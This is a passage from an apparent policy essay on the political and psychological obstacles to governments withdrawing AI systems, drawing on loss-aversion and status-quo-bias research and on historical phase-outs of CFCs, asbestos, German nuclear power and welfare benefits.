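One explanation for the status quo bias is loss aversion. Switching means giving up some advantages and gaining others, and a person who weighs losses more heavily will stay put unless the gains are much larger. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who developed this theory, gave the value *v* of a gain or loss *x* as:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 if *x* ≥ 0, and *v*(*x*) = −*λ*(−*x*)^0.88 if *x* < 0

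Here *x* is the change from a reference point, which is usually what the person has now, and *λ* is the loss-aversion coefficient. Because the exponent is below 1, a second $100 matters slightly less than the first. Tversky and Kahneman put *λ* at 2.25, based on the hypothetical bets of 25 graduate students. At that value, a person would risk $100 on a coin toss only if she could win about $251. This figure ignores the theory's separate adjustments for probability.

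Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean loss aversion coefficient of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Individual estimates vary far more than this interval. In an earlier working paper version (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), they ranged from 0.04 to 23.46, and the middle half lay between 1.34 and about 2.4. The most extreme values tended to be the least precise.

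In the example of the five firms and 200 million adults, withdrawal gives the public $80 billion and costs the firms $50 billion. A legislator who adds up everyone's gains and losses, but multiplies the losses by *λ*, will reject the withdrawal if *λ* exceeds 1.6, because 1.6 times $50 billion is $80 billion. If she also applies the curve in Tversky and Kahneman's formula to the two totals, the threshold falls to about 1.51.

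Published averages lie on both sides of these thresholds. Brown and colleagues cite two earlier meta-analyses that found smaller coefficients. Neumann and Böckenholt reported 1.49 from studies of how consumers choose brands, or 1.73 after allowing for differences between the studies, and Walasek and colleagues reported 1.31 from a re-analysis of 19 datasets on bets.

| Estimate | Coefficient | What the $50 billion loss feels like | Would she support a withdrawal worth $80 billion? |
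|---|---|---|---|
| Walasek and colleagues | 1.31 | $65.5 billion | Yes |
| Neumann and Böckenholt, basic figure | 1.49 | $74.5 billion | Yes |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | $97.8 billion | No |
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | $112.5 billion | No |

The higher figures may also overstate the general public's loss aversion. About half of the studies in Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis used university populations. Chapman and colleagues found that about half of Americans are loss tolerant, compared with only about a quarter of students in laboratories. More than four-fifths of the studies in the meta-analysis also concerned money, and people may react differently when the loss involves a welfare office or a companion chatbot.

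The result also depends on the legislator seeing the $80 billion as a gain. If she sees it as harm that the public will suffer unless she acts, both sides of the comparison are losses. The coefficient *λ* then multiplies both and cancels out, so the withdrawal looks worthwhile. That view is easier to defend for a future catastrophe, which would leave people worse off than they are today, than for a faulty system whose harms they already live with.

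### The dispute over loss aversion

Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is a general feature of human choice. Gal and Rucker (2017) reviewed the evidence in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* and concluded that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains. According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), Gal's doubts began when he ran a classic experiment that typically finds people value a mug more if they own it. He got the same result, but noticed that most of his participants hardly cared about the mugs, and began to suspect that they kept them out of inertia.

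*The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) describes how Gal and Rucker tested this idea by giving people either a pen or a chocolate bar. When asked whether they wanted to exchange, people tended to keep what they had. When everyone had to choose between keeping their item and swapping it for the other, ownership made little difference, and about the same share chose the pen whichever item they had started with.

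Collins finds this more convincing than Gal and Rucker's other experiments, some of which relied on imaginary exchanges. But he notes that making people choose may change what they regard as the status quo, in which case loss aversion could still explain the result. In other research that Gal described in 2006, people traded identical goods once they received a nickel for the trouble, so even a slight reluctance to bother trading can be mistaken for attachment.

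Whether inertia or loss aversion keeps AI systems in place affects what could overcome resistance to withdrawing them. If the cause is inertia, a legislature could remove most of the systems' advantage by making each agency's authority to use AI expire on a fixed date, so that someone has to decide whether to renew it. If the cause is loss aversion, officials who review a system will still overvalue what they would lose, and an expiry date will help much less.

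Researchers also disagree about small losses. The psychologists Eyal Ert and Ido Erev found that loss aversion appears when the stakes are large or when rejecting a bet is the status quo, and disappears when an experiment removes these and a few other features. In *Moderating Loss Aversion* (2020), Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues responded to critics of loss aversion with five samples totalling 17,720 people. They found that people with more knowledge or experience of the subject were less loss averse, but that people at every level of both were still loss averse.

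Zeif and Yechiam then obtained the same result using the same method. But in five studies with 2,001 participants that presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order, they found no loss aversion for small amounts. The open-research group FORRT classifies this replication as mixed in its database entry on *Moderating Loss Aversion*.

Withdrawal could be harder if loss aversion appears only when the stakes are large. The few people who would lose a great deal would weigh their losses more heavily than equal gains, while those who stood to gain or lose a few dollars would weigh gains and losses about equally. Applying a single loss-aversion coefficient to everyone would miss this difference and exaggerate the resistance of ordinary users, most of whom have little to lose.

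### Whether politicians are more biased than citizens

Experiments on politicians are especially relevant here because politicians, unlike students and online volunteers, decide whether a country withdraws an AI system. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) compared how serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and people who do not hold office responded to decision tasks. The politicians were more likely to stick with a policy when the question presented it as the status quo. They were also more likely to keep investing in something that had already cost a lot, and describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses strongly affected the risks they would take.

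Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, tested members of the Dutch parliament with standard choices between risky options and with hypothetical political decisions. The MPs departed from the economist's model of rational choice in the direction Tversky and Kahneman's theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. In the political decisions, whether they saw an outcome as a gain or a loss seemed to depend more on the votes at stake than on the policy result.

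Politicians therefore seem to be more biased than citizens towards existing policies, but may be slightly less biased when choosing between risky bets. These findings are compatible, since a person can judge odds well and still dislike overturning a policy. The three-country study is more relevant to withdrawal because its participants chose between keeping and changing a policy. The preference for continuing to fund costly projects would also affect decisions about AI, because an agency has often spent heavily on a system by the time its failures become clear.

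Politicians' greater bias is surprising if experience reduces loss aversion, as Mrkva and colleagues found. Politicians may be more biased because they have to defend their past decisions in public. A minister who withdraws an AI system that her own party introduced has to explain why it was there. A new government would not have to defend the earlier decision, so a change of government may be a good time to withdraw a system.

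If politicians measure losses in votes, a withdrawal that helps 200 million people slightly may win them very few, while the firms' employees and most devoted users may switch parties over it. But Tversky and Kahneman's theory predicts that people who expect a loss take more risks. A government that expects to lose the next election might therefore risk a controversial withdrawal that a popular government would avoid.

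### The price of giving up AI

People often want much more money to give something up than they would have paid to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. In *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (1991), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler describe an economist who bought wine for $10 a bottle that later became worth $200. He drinks some of it occasionally, but would not sell a bottle or buy another for $200.

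Surveys put AI users in the wine owner's position by asking how much money they would accept to give up something they already have. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, reported that American users wanted an average of $98 to go without generative AI for a month, or roughly $97 billion a year across about 82 million users. By March 2026, in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the average was $124.50. The median had more than tripled in eight months to $11.40. The tools may have improved, people may have grown used to them, or both.

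A survey that measures only what people would accept cannot show how much of the price reflects loss aversion, but the meta-analysis allows a rough estimate. If users weigh losing the tools 1.955 times as heavily as gaining them and treat the payment as an ordinary gain, the median of $11.40 would correspond to a value of about $5.80 for someone who did not already have the tools. The average of $124.50 would correspond to at least $64, and the yearly total of $172 billion to at least $88 billion. The last two figures are minimums because the survey capped each person's loss at $500, and some people would probably have asked for much more.

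This estimate assumes that the coefficient applies to AI tools, which is uncertain. Brown and colleagues left out studies that compare buying and selling prices because most were not designed to measure loss aversion. Factors other than loss aversion can also raise the price people ask. Collins notes that a seller may think about an item's market price, while a buyer thinks about what it is worth to her and what she can afford. Inertia probably explains little here, because the survey made each person choose between keeping the tools and taking the money.

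A loss of about $11 may be too small to provoke much loss aversion, so most users would probably not campaign against a temporary shutdown. The 12% who turned down $500 would be more likely to resist.

### Legislatures and the new status quo

Laboratory experiments can show that people favour an option because it is already in place, since researchers can vary which option is in place and keep everything else the same. Historical cases rarely show this, because a policy may have lasted simply because it was good. The experiments are weaker evidence of how strong the effect is in a legislature, where members bargain, follow their parties and hear from lobbyists. Legislators also mostly impose losses on other people, while most experiments on loss aversion concern a person's own money. The questions about the water supply and the safety budget come closer, because students were deciding for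 others, and the status quo still influenced them.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected status quo bias to be stronger outside the laboratory. Their questionnaire always listed the alternatives, while a real official may never notice that there is a decision to make. People in organisations also have habits, past statements to defend, and colleagues who prefer continuity. These conditions seem to apply to government software, which can run for years without anyone voting on it. But the students who answered the questionnaire had no stake in their answers and at most 25 minutes to complete it, and the bias was weaker for people with strong preferences. A legislator with firm views on AI may therefore be less affected than the students were.

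As in Alesina and Passarelli's model, the same bias could protect a withdrawal once it had happened. On the questionnaire's figures, a proposal to restore an AI system that a legislature had already removed would need about 61% support on its merits to pass. Xiao and colleagues cite a study of car insurance that shows how a law can create this kind of advantage for the status quo. Pennsylvania drivers started with a full right to sue and could give up part of it for a lower premium, and 75% kept the full right. New Jersey drivers started with a limited right and could pay more for the full one, and only 20% did.

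The evidence is less clear on how quickly a new arrangement becomes the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to choose an airline's fleet for a good year and then a bad one, or the other way round, to see whether the first choice influenced the second. In one version, 87% chose a large fleet for the good year when it came first, but only 66% did when it came second, after many had chosen a small fleet for the bad year. The effect was not statistically significant in two of the four versions, and in one of those the difference was in the opposite direction.

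People can also stay attached to something after it is gone. Coca-Cola replaced its original drink with a sweeter one that people, including loyal Coke drinkers, had preferred in blind tests. Customers remained loyal to the original, and after the company brought it back, it outsold the new drink by three to one. A government that withdraws a popular AI product may face similar pressure to restore it from users who remember it. The Harvard health plans suggest that this pressure would fade as new people arrived, since newcomers had no attachment to the old plan and few chose it. For example, welfare officers hired after an agency dropped its software would not remember working with it.

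The wording of the law could also decide which side benefits from inertia. If a moratorium on companion chatbots ends after two years, companies and users can regard the chatbots as normal and the ban as an interruption, and the ban will lapse if legislators do nothing. If the ban lasts until a legislature repeals it, the companies need a majority to bring the chatbots back.

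## How other entrenched products and programmes were withdrawn

Governments have sometimes overcome the resistance that these experiments measure, though it has usually taken decades. Since the 1970s they have tried to withdraw ozone-destroying chemicals, asbestos, German nuclear power and various welfare benefits. All were long established and had defenders with a great deal to lose.

### CFCs and DuPont's change of position

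Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. A phase-out would make everyone slightly safer, while the losses would fall first on a handful of major producers. The largest, DuPont, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

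*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont went from defending CFCs to supporting a ban. At first the company behaved much as Olson would predict. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat, but asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for that research. A spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

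Consumers turned away from CFCs before the government restricted them. In 1975 the household-products company Johnson Wax announced that it would drop CFCs from its spray cans. Other large companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. American regulators then restricted CFCs in aerosols, but European governments did not, and American CFC producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. They now had too much capacity, and for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation.

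Political pressure eased in the early 1980s, when the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped paying for research on alternatives to CFCs. Its scientists had identified several by the late 1970s, but the company did not support a ban for years afterward. All of the alternatives were too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more while they could still buy CFCs.

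In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers were still arguing about its cause, but the hole frightened people as a declining trend had not, and DuPont's managers came to believe that strict American rules were inevitable. In September 1986 the company backed a worldwide limit on CFC production. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. A worldwide limit would turn a barely profitable product into a lucrative one, whereas American rules alone would have helped foreign competitors, as the aerosol restrictions had.

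Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by 2000. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. DuPont later told Congress that it had acted voluntarily and on the basis of the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think that the company had in effect decided in 1986, for commercial reasons. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the scientific findings also made tighter regulation more likely, which made CFC substitutes more valuable.

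DuPont's change of position moved the ban out of the entrepreneurial cell of Wilson's table, because a few firms now stood to gain from it. Many of the losses were also spread thinly. CFCs made up a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, so the companies that bought CFCs could absorb a higher price. They mainly wanted a transition slow enough that they could keep using their existing equipment. Small producers lost the most, especially those in developing countries that could not make the new chemicals. In 1990 industrialised countries agreed to set up a fund for developing countries, but they refused to make companies license their technology.

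DuPont's forecasts of disruption changed with its interests. The Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects industry warnings, records DuPont's testimony in January 1990 that bringing the CFC phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". In 1991 DuPont executives urged the EPA, the American environmental regulator, to speed up the phase-out. President Bush then set a deadline of the end of 1995, six months earlier than the date DuPont had warned against. Demand for the two main CFCs fell faster than DuPont had expected, and electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. A company's predictions of disruption are therefore weak evidence while it still opposes a withdrawal.

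The phase-out has lasted, though governments had to strengthen it several times. Falkner (2005) describes the 1987 treaty as a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, which later revisions transformed. INSEAD's (2026) case study of DuPont says the company's decision eventually contributed to the healing of the ozone layer, which scientists documented 30 years later. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* criticised the treaty for still allowing developing countries to use CFCs until 2010 and permitting HCFCs, one family of substitutes, until 2040. Another family, HFCs, contributes to global warming. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, DuPont supported phasing those out too, and one of its managers explained that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

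### Asbestos in the United States

Asbestos had a great many identifiable victims and CFCs had none, yet the American government took 35 years to ban the last common type of asbestos.

Inhaled asbestos fibres cause cancer and lung disease, usually decades after exposure. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA ordered companies to stop making and selling almost all asbestos products by 1997. The ban would impose losses on the makers of asbestos pipes, brakes, roofing and similar goods, and protect future workers and residents, who did not know they were at risk.

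Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the agency to choose the least burdensome measure that would protect the public adequately. The judges held that the EPA had not shown that milder measures would fail, and had not properly considered whether substitutes might also be dangerous. They also thought the benefits too small to justify the cost, which for pipes, shingles and roof coatings they put at $200–300 million to save about seven lives.

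The least-burdensome test built status quo bias into the law. A company could keep selling asbestos without proving anything, while the EPA had to show that a ban was better than every milder option. Counting the benefits product by product also made each ban look expensive, since no single product accounted for many future deaths. The EPA almost entirely stopped trying to ban existing chemicals until Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

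Asbestos nevertheless nearly disappeared from the American economy. Consumption peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 and had fallen to a few hundred tonnes a year or less by the 2020s. Most of the fall came before the 1989 rule. Workers who became ill sued asbestos suppliers, and Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Each worker's claim was large enough to be worth a lawyer's time, so they did not face Olson's problem. Their lawsuits did more to remove asbestos than the regulator did, but they came after many people had been exposed.

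The 2016 amendments removed the least-burdensome test, and in March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining known uses of chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos that companies still imported. These uses included diaphragms for making chlorine, sheet gaskets for chemical plants, and some friction products for vehicles and industry, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. By then few companies had much to lose, and the EPA gave some chlorine producers up to 12 years to convert.

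Industry groups sued because they thought the EPA had gone too far, unions and public-health groups because they thought it had not gone far enough, and the case went to the Fifth Circuit again. In June 2025 the Trump administration asked the court to pause the case while it reconsidered parts of the rule, a process that could take two and a half years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Seeks Changes in Asbestos Rule Affecting Chlorine Makers* (2025). Three weeks later it abandoned the plan to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025).

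The US Chamber of Commerce still wanted the court to strike down the rule (Curley, 2026, *Chamber Tells 5th Circ. EPA Asbestos Ban Goes Too Far*), but the industry's case was shrinking. The chemical company Olin left the lawsuit in May 2026, according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization's *Follow ADAO to Court* (2026). A coalition led by the American Chemistry Council then dropped one of its three claims. Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026) explains that the affected companies were already complying with the requirement that claim challenged, so winning would no longer have helped them. This fits Fernandez and Rodrik's argument that a change becomes harder to reverse once people have adapted to it.

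*EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court* (Borst, 2026) reports that the judges appeared ready to side with the EPA at the hearing on 1 June 2026. They mainly asked whether any of the challengers had the right to sue. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Seeks Standing Evidence in EPA's Asbestos Case* (2026) reports that they pointed to an earlier ruling that requires clear evidence of injury. Later that month the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026) asked to file four more declarations, and the court had not yet ruled. The judges also asked industry for evidence of injury, but companies can usually provide it more easily because they can show their costs, whereas a person who wants a stricter rule can often show only a slightly higher chance of becoming ill.

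### Germany's nuclear exit

Four utilities, E.ON, RWE, EnBW and Vattenfall, stood to bear most of the losses from Germany's exit from nuclear power. The benefits, a lower risk of an accident and less radioactive waste, would be spread over the whole population. Olson would expect a campaign to fail under those conditions. But opponents of nuclear power had been organising since the 1970s, and from 1980, unlike most diffuse interests, they had a political party, the Greens, that depended heavily on the issue for its support.

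The German Greens entered national government in 1998 as partners of the Social Democrats, and in June 2000 the coalition agreed with the utilities to phase out nuclear power. Each reactor could produce a fixed amount of electricity, based on a working life of about 32 years, and would then close. The government promised not to interfere with the reactors in the meantime. Parliament passed the agreement into law in 2002. It cost the utilities little at first, since they could expect to recover most of their investment.

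It also gave them time to wait for a friendlier government. In autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats extended the lives of the 17 remaining reactors by an average of 12 years, though it also taxed their fuel. Days after the Fukushima disaster began in Japan in March 2011, Merkel ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down, and an eighth, which was already idle, never restarted. Later that month her party lost control of Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for more than half a century, and the Greens came to lead a state government for the first time. In June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close the remaining reactors by the end of 2022.

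Fukushima revealed little new about German reactors, and most countries with nuclear power kept it. Germany differed because much of its public was already hostile to nuclear power, the Greens were ready to win votes on the issue, and officials had worked out how an exit would operate. The accident gave Merkel a reason to act quickly, but without those conditions she would probably have had less to fear from doing nothing.

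Germany's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power lasted, unlike its 2002 phase-out law. The parties that had extended the reactors' lives voted to close them, so no large party was committed to reversing the exit, and the eight immediate closures were hard to undo. The utilities sued, and the Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the government owed them some compensation. In 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion.

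After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the German government let the country's last three reactors run for an extra three and a half months, and they closed on 15 April 2023. A poll that month for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans thought the closure was wrong. By then, however, the reactors would close on the existing date unless the government acted, and keeping them would have required a new law and new fuel.

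The exit also had diffuse losers. Coal and gas plants generated some of the electricity that the reactors would have produced, and the people who breathed the extra pollution could not know which of them it had harmed. They had no party of their own, and they lost to another large, scattered group that had spent decades organising.

### Welfare cuts and the voters who might punish them

Pierson looked for deep welfare cuts in Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden and found very few. Sweden was a hard test for his theory, because its government deficit exceeded 14% of national income in 1993 and a centre-right coalition was in power. The coalition lowered unemployment benefit from 90% to 80% of previous pay and raised the retirement age by one year, but it did not change the system's structure. The Social Democrats won the 1994 election with one of their highest vote totals, after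 promising to reduce the deficit mainly by raising taxes.

Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters are loss averse. To avoid blame, they may keep an issue off the agenda, find a scapegoat, pass the decision to someone else, or join the popular side once it is clear.

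According to Pierson, a government that still wants to cut can compensate the groups that matter most politically, bring in the opposition so that every party shares the blame, or make the loss hard to notice, for example by letting inflation erode a benefit. He thinks deep cuts are more likely when a government is popular enough to survive losing votes, or when a budget crisis lets it claim to be saving the programme. An agency could also make the withdrawal of AI hard to notice by letting a software contract expire without announcing a decision.

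The fear that voters will punish welfare cuts may be exaggerated. In *The electoral consequences of welfare state changes*, Ahrens and Bandau (2023) studied 484 cases of a party in government in 20 European countries between 1970 and 2019. They compared the change in each party's vote with changes in social spending, in the generosity of pensions and unemployment benefits, and, for five countries, in the law, allowing for the state of the economy and the party's time in office. They found practically no sign that parties lost votes after cuts or won them after expansions, even where punishment seemed most likely, such as when a left-wing party made the cut or when the cut came shortly before an election. They still expect a government that halved pensions to suffer badly.

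Polls show more of a reaction. Lee, Jensen and colleagues (2017), in *Risky business*, counted every change to pension and unemployment law in Britain from 1946 to 2014 and in Denmark from 1957 to 2014, and compared the counts with support for the government the following year. In Britain, each pension cut lowered support by about 1.2 percentage points, and each expansion raised it by about 0.7. Each cut to unemployment benefits lowered support by 0.6 points, and each expansion raised it by 2.3. Danish voters also reacted to pension changes, but their support for the government unexpectedly fell when it expanded unemployment benefits.

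Lee and colleagues found no general tendency for voters to react more strongly to cuts than to expansions, contrary to what Weaver and Pierson assumed. When a British government cut pensions and expanded them in the same year, its support did not change measurably. This evidence is rough because it treats small and large cuts alike, but it suggests that compensation can work. A government that withdraws an AI system might protect itself by giving the affected agency more staff at the same time.

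Governments may avoid the cuts that would lose them the most votes, which would make cutting look safer in election results than it is. Huebscher, Sattler and Wagner (2021), in *Voter responses to fiscal austerity*, got around this problem by asking people in five European countries how they would respond to proposed budget measures. Support for re-electing the government fell sharply when it proposed austerity, and people objected more to spending cuts than to tax increases. Alesina, Ciminelli and colleagues (2024), in *Austerity and elections*, instead studied measures that 14 advanced economies actually announced over 30 years. Packages made up mostly of tax increases lost parties votes, while spending cuts mainly hurt parties that had not campaigned for smaller government.

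Selection could explain much of the difference. Governments tend to make the spending cuts they expect voters to accept, while researchers can ask survey respondents about cuts that no government would attempt. Respondents also do not hear the government defend its plan, so their reaction may be harsher than it would be in a real campaign.

Lindbom, in *Do voters punish political parties that propose and/or implement welfare retrenchment*, argues that many of the cuts in earlier studies were hard for voters to notice, so voters could not be expected to punish them. Horn (2018), in *The Long-Term Electoral Consequences of Unpopular Reforms*, followed parties over five elections and concluded that welfare cuts permanently damage left-wing governments, because their supporters care most about the programmes. On this evidence, a party that has campaigned against AI would risk less by withdrawing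 a system than a party whose own voters rely on it.

### Why some reforms last

Passing a withdrawal does not guarantee that it will last. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik follows a series of American reforms after Congress enacted them. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes these as reforms for the general public that lacked the support of powerful interest groups and often faced their opposition. Patashnik concludes that such reforms last when they destroy the network of agencies, legislators and lobbyists that ran the old policy, and so change which interests politicians hear from.

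Airline deregulation is one of his examples of a reform that lasted. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which American airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress then phased out these powers, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Airlines rebuilt their networks around large hub airports, and many of those that had depended on regulation went bankrupt. When passengers later complained about service or high fares on some routes, no agency was left to restore the old system, and the surviving airlines had invested in the new one.

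Congress partly reversed its 1996 reform of farm subsidies. The reform replaced payments linked to crop prices with fixed payments that were to shrink over seven years, but it left the agriculture committees and the farm lobbies as they were. When prices fell in 1998, Congress approved emergency aid, and a new farm law brought back price-linked payments in 2002. Patashnik treats the reform as a mixed case, because farmers kept most of the freedom it had given them to choose what to plant.

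The same difference could arise with AI. Suppose a welfare agency stops using a fraud detector but keeps the supplier contract, the data feeds and the team that ran it. The agency could restart the system within days of the next budget squeeze. If it instead ends the contract and hires claims assessors, they and their union will have a reason to defend the new arrangement.

### How AI compares

Four features help to explain the outcomes, and AI differs from the earlier cases on each of them.

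| Case | Substitutes | Visible harm | Time in wide use before the first attempt to withdraw it | Producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | New chemicals from the same companies, at a higher price | The ozone hole, but no identifiable victims | About four decades | Fewer than half a dozen major ones |
| Asbestos | Other materials for most products | Many sick workers | Many decades | Many in 1989, few by 2024 |
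| German nuclear power | Coal, gas, renewables and imports | An accident in another country | About three decades | Four main utilities |
| Welfare benefits | Only what the government offers instead | The people who lose benefits | Decades | The state |
| General-purpose AI | Older models or human staff, depending on the level of withdrawal | Some identifiable victims, but none of a future catastrophe | Less than four years | Few frontier developers, many firms that build on their models |

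DuPont could sell replacements for the CFCs it gave up. An AI developer can do the same when it retires an old model and moves users to a new one. But when a welfare office replaces software with people, the software supplier has no replacement to sell. Maxwell and Briscoe warned that the CFC case was a poor guide to climate change, where the costs of action would be concentrated and the benefits dispersed. A halt to frontier AI development has the same problem, except that a developer that already sold the best model might gain if no rival could train a better one, and so might break with the rest of the industry and support the halt.

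Identifiable victims were neither necessary nor sufficient for withdrawal. Lawsuits by asbestos victims bankrupted manufacturers, but a court still struck down most of the 1989 rule. Governments acted after the ozone hole and Fukushima despite having almost no victims at home. Both events, however, followed years of campaigning. A serious AI accident might change little in a country where nobody had prepared a law, built a coalition or worked out what would replace the system.

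These withdrawals were slow. Molina and Rowland published their theory 21 years before the American CFC deadline, and the German exit took 23 years from the first agreement with the utilities. The chemicals and reactors changed little in that time, so a decision made in one decade still applied in the next. An AI model may be obsolete within a year, so a ban that took 20 years to pass would have to be written around what a system can do, or how much computing power went into it, rather than around particular models.

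Fast adoption makes AI easier to withdraw in one respect. Most adults who use these tools remember working without them, while few people in 1987 remembered life before CFC refrigeration. That advantage will shrink as offices lose the skills that the software replaced, a process Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The CFC industry had only a few producers, which helped both them and governments. Each company had enough at stake to lobby hard, and small rivals could not easily make the replacement chemicals, while regulators had only a few companies to bargain with. Frontier AI developers are similarly few. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run it. To withdraw the model, governments would have to deal with thousands of owners instead of persuading a few companies to close their factories.

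### Withdrawals that nobody attempted

All of these cases are on record because someone tried to end the product or programme. Suppose that 100 products are harmful enough to justify withdrawal. If governments try to withdraw ten and succeed with seven, a historian who studies only the attempts will find a success rate of 70%, although 93 of the 100 products are still in use. If politicians keep unpopular issues off the agenda, as Weaver describes, most of the other 90 products would not appear in the archives.

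Losing one case in 1991 discouraged the EPA from trying to ban other chemicals for a quarter of a century. Counts of failed bans leave out bans that were never attempted, so they may miss a lot. Concentrated interests may therefore win most often when officials expect to lose and don't try.

There are also too few cases to tell which feature mattered most. DuPont saw a profit in substitutes shortly after the ozone hole frightened the public, so we cannot tell whether either reason alone would have led it to support a limit. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary, but a single case cannot establish that.

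A better study would list the products that scientists had identified as harmful by a fixed date, say 1980, and record what happened to each, including those that no government ever proposed to ban. Ahrens and Bandau's study of welfare comes closer than the histories do, because it includes governments that cut nothing, but it cannot show how voters would have treated a government that made the cuts others were afraid to make.

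## Lobbying, elections and opinion polls

Histories of famous bans leave out the proposals that were never adopted. Political scientists who study lobbying have tried to avoid this problem by listing many proposals, recording who wanted each one, and counting how many succeeded.

### How often policy changes

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues studied 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They asked a random sample of lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, so the list includes obscure issues as well as famous ones. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, identified who was on each side, and followed each issue for up to four years.

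On about 60% of the issues, policy was the same at the end as at the beginning. When it did change, it usually changed a lot. Baumgartner and colleagues also measured each side's resources, including lobbying budgets, campaign donations and former officials on the payroll. These resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and failed efforts.

That is surprising to anyone who expects five firms to beat 200 million adults. Part of the explanation is that most issues had businesses, unions, charities and officials on both sides, so the two sides often had similar resources. Defending a policy is also easier than changing it. People who want change must win attention and then get through every committee and vote, while defenders need to raise enough doubt at only one of those points.

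This design is good at showing whether the richer side wins once lobbyists are working on an issue. It cannot show whether money kept other issues from reaching that stage or produced the policy that people now defend. Baumgartner and colleagues think money often did produce that policy, because existing policy reflects earlier contests in which wealthy groups had the advantage. An AI system already in use is existing policy, so on this record a proposal to withdraw one would succeed about two times in five even if its supporters had as much money as its opponents.

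### Whether the public gets what it wants

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question they estimated support among people at the median and 90th percentile of income, and scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

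The median citizen's preference predicted the outcome fairly well on its own, but its effect almost vanished when Gilens and Page put all three measures into one equation. The effect was 0.03 for the median citizen, 0.76 for affluent citizens and 0.56 for interest groups, where 1 would mean that moving from the lowest support to the highest turned certain failure into certain success. The public also faced the bias towards existing policy that Baumgartner and colleagues found. Proposals with about 80% support became policy only about 43% of the time.

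The strongest replies concern the 0.03 estimate of the median citizen's influence. Median and affluent citizens mostly want the same things, and the measures of their preferences have a correlation of 0.78. When two imprecise measures are that closely correlated, a regression can attribute the influence of both groups to one. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used simulations to argue that the test is likely to understate the median citizen's influence by a wide margin. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, counted outcomes directly and found that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. On those, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

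Gilens and Page answer that a citizen who gets what she wants only because richer people want it too has no influence of her own. That is a fair point about democracy, but the number of disagreements makes it hard to believe that the median citizen has almost no influence. The equation also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so it left out most of what decided these proposals.

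Both sides of the dispute accept that large majorities often fail to change policy, and for withdrawing AI this matters more than the dispute itself. The survey questions also cover only proposals that pollsters thought worth asking about. Those would probably include a halt to frontier development, but almost certainly not a county's decision to drop its fraud-detection software. Lobbying would matter more in the county's case because few voters would be watching.

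### Who paid for the fight over AI

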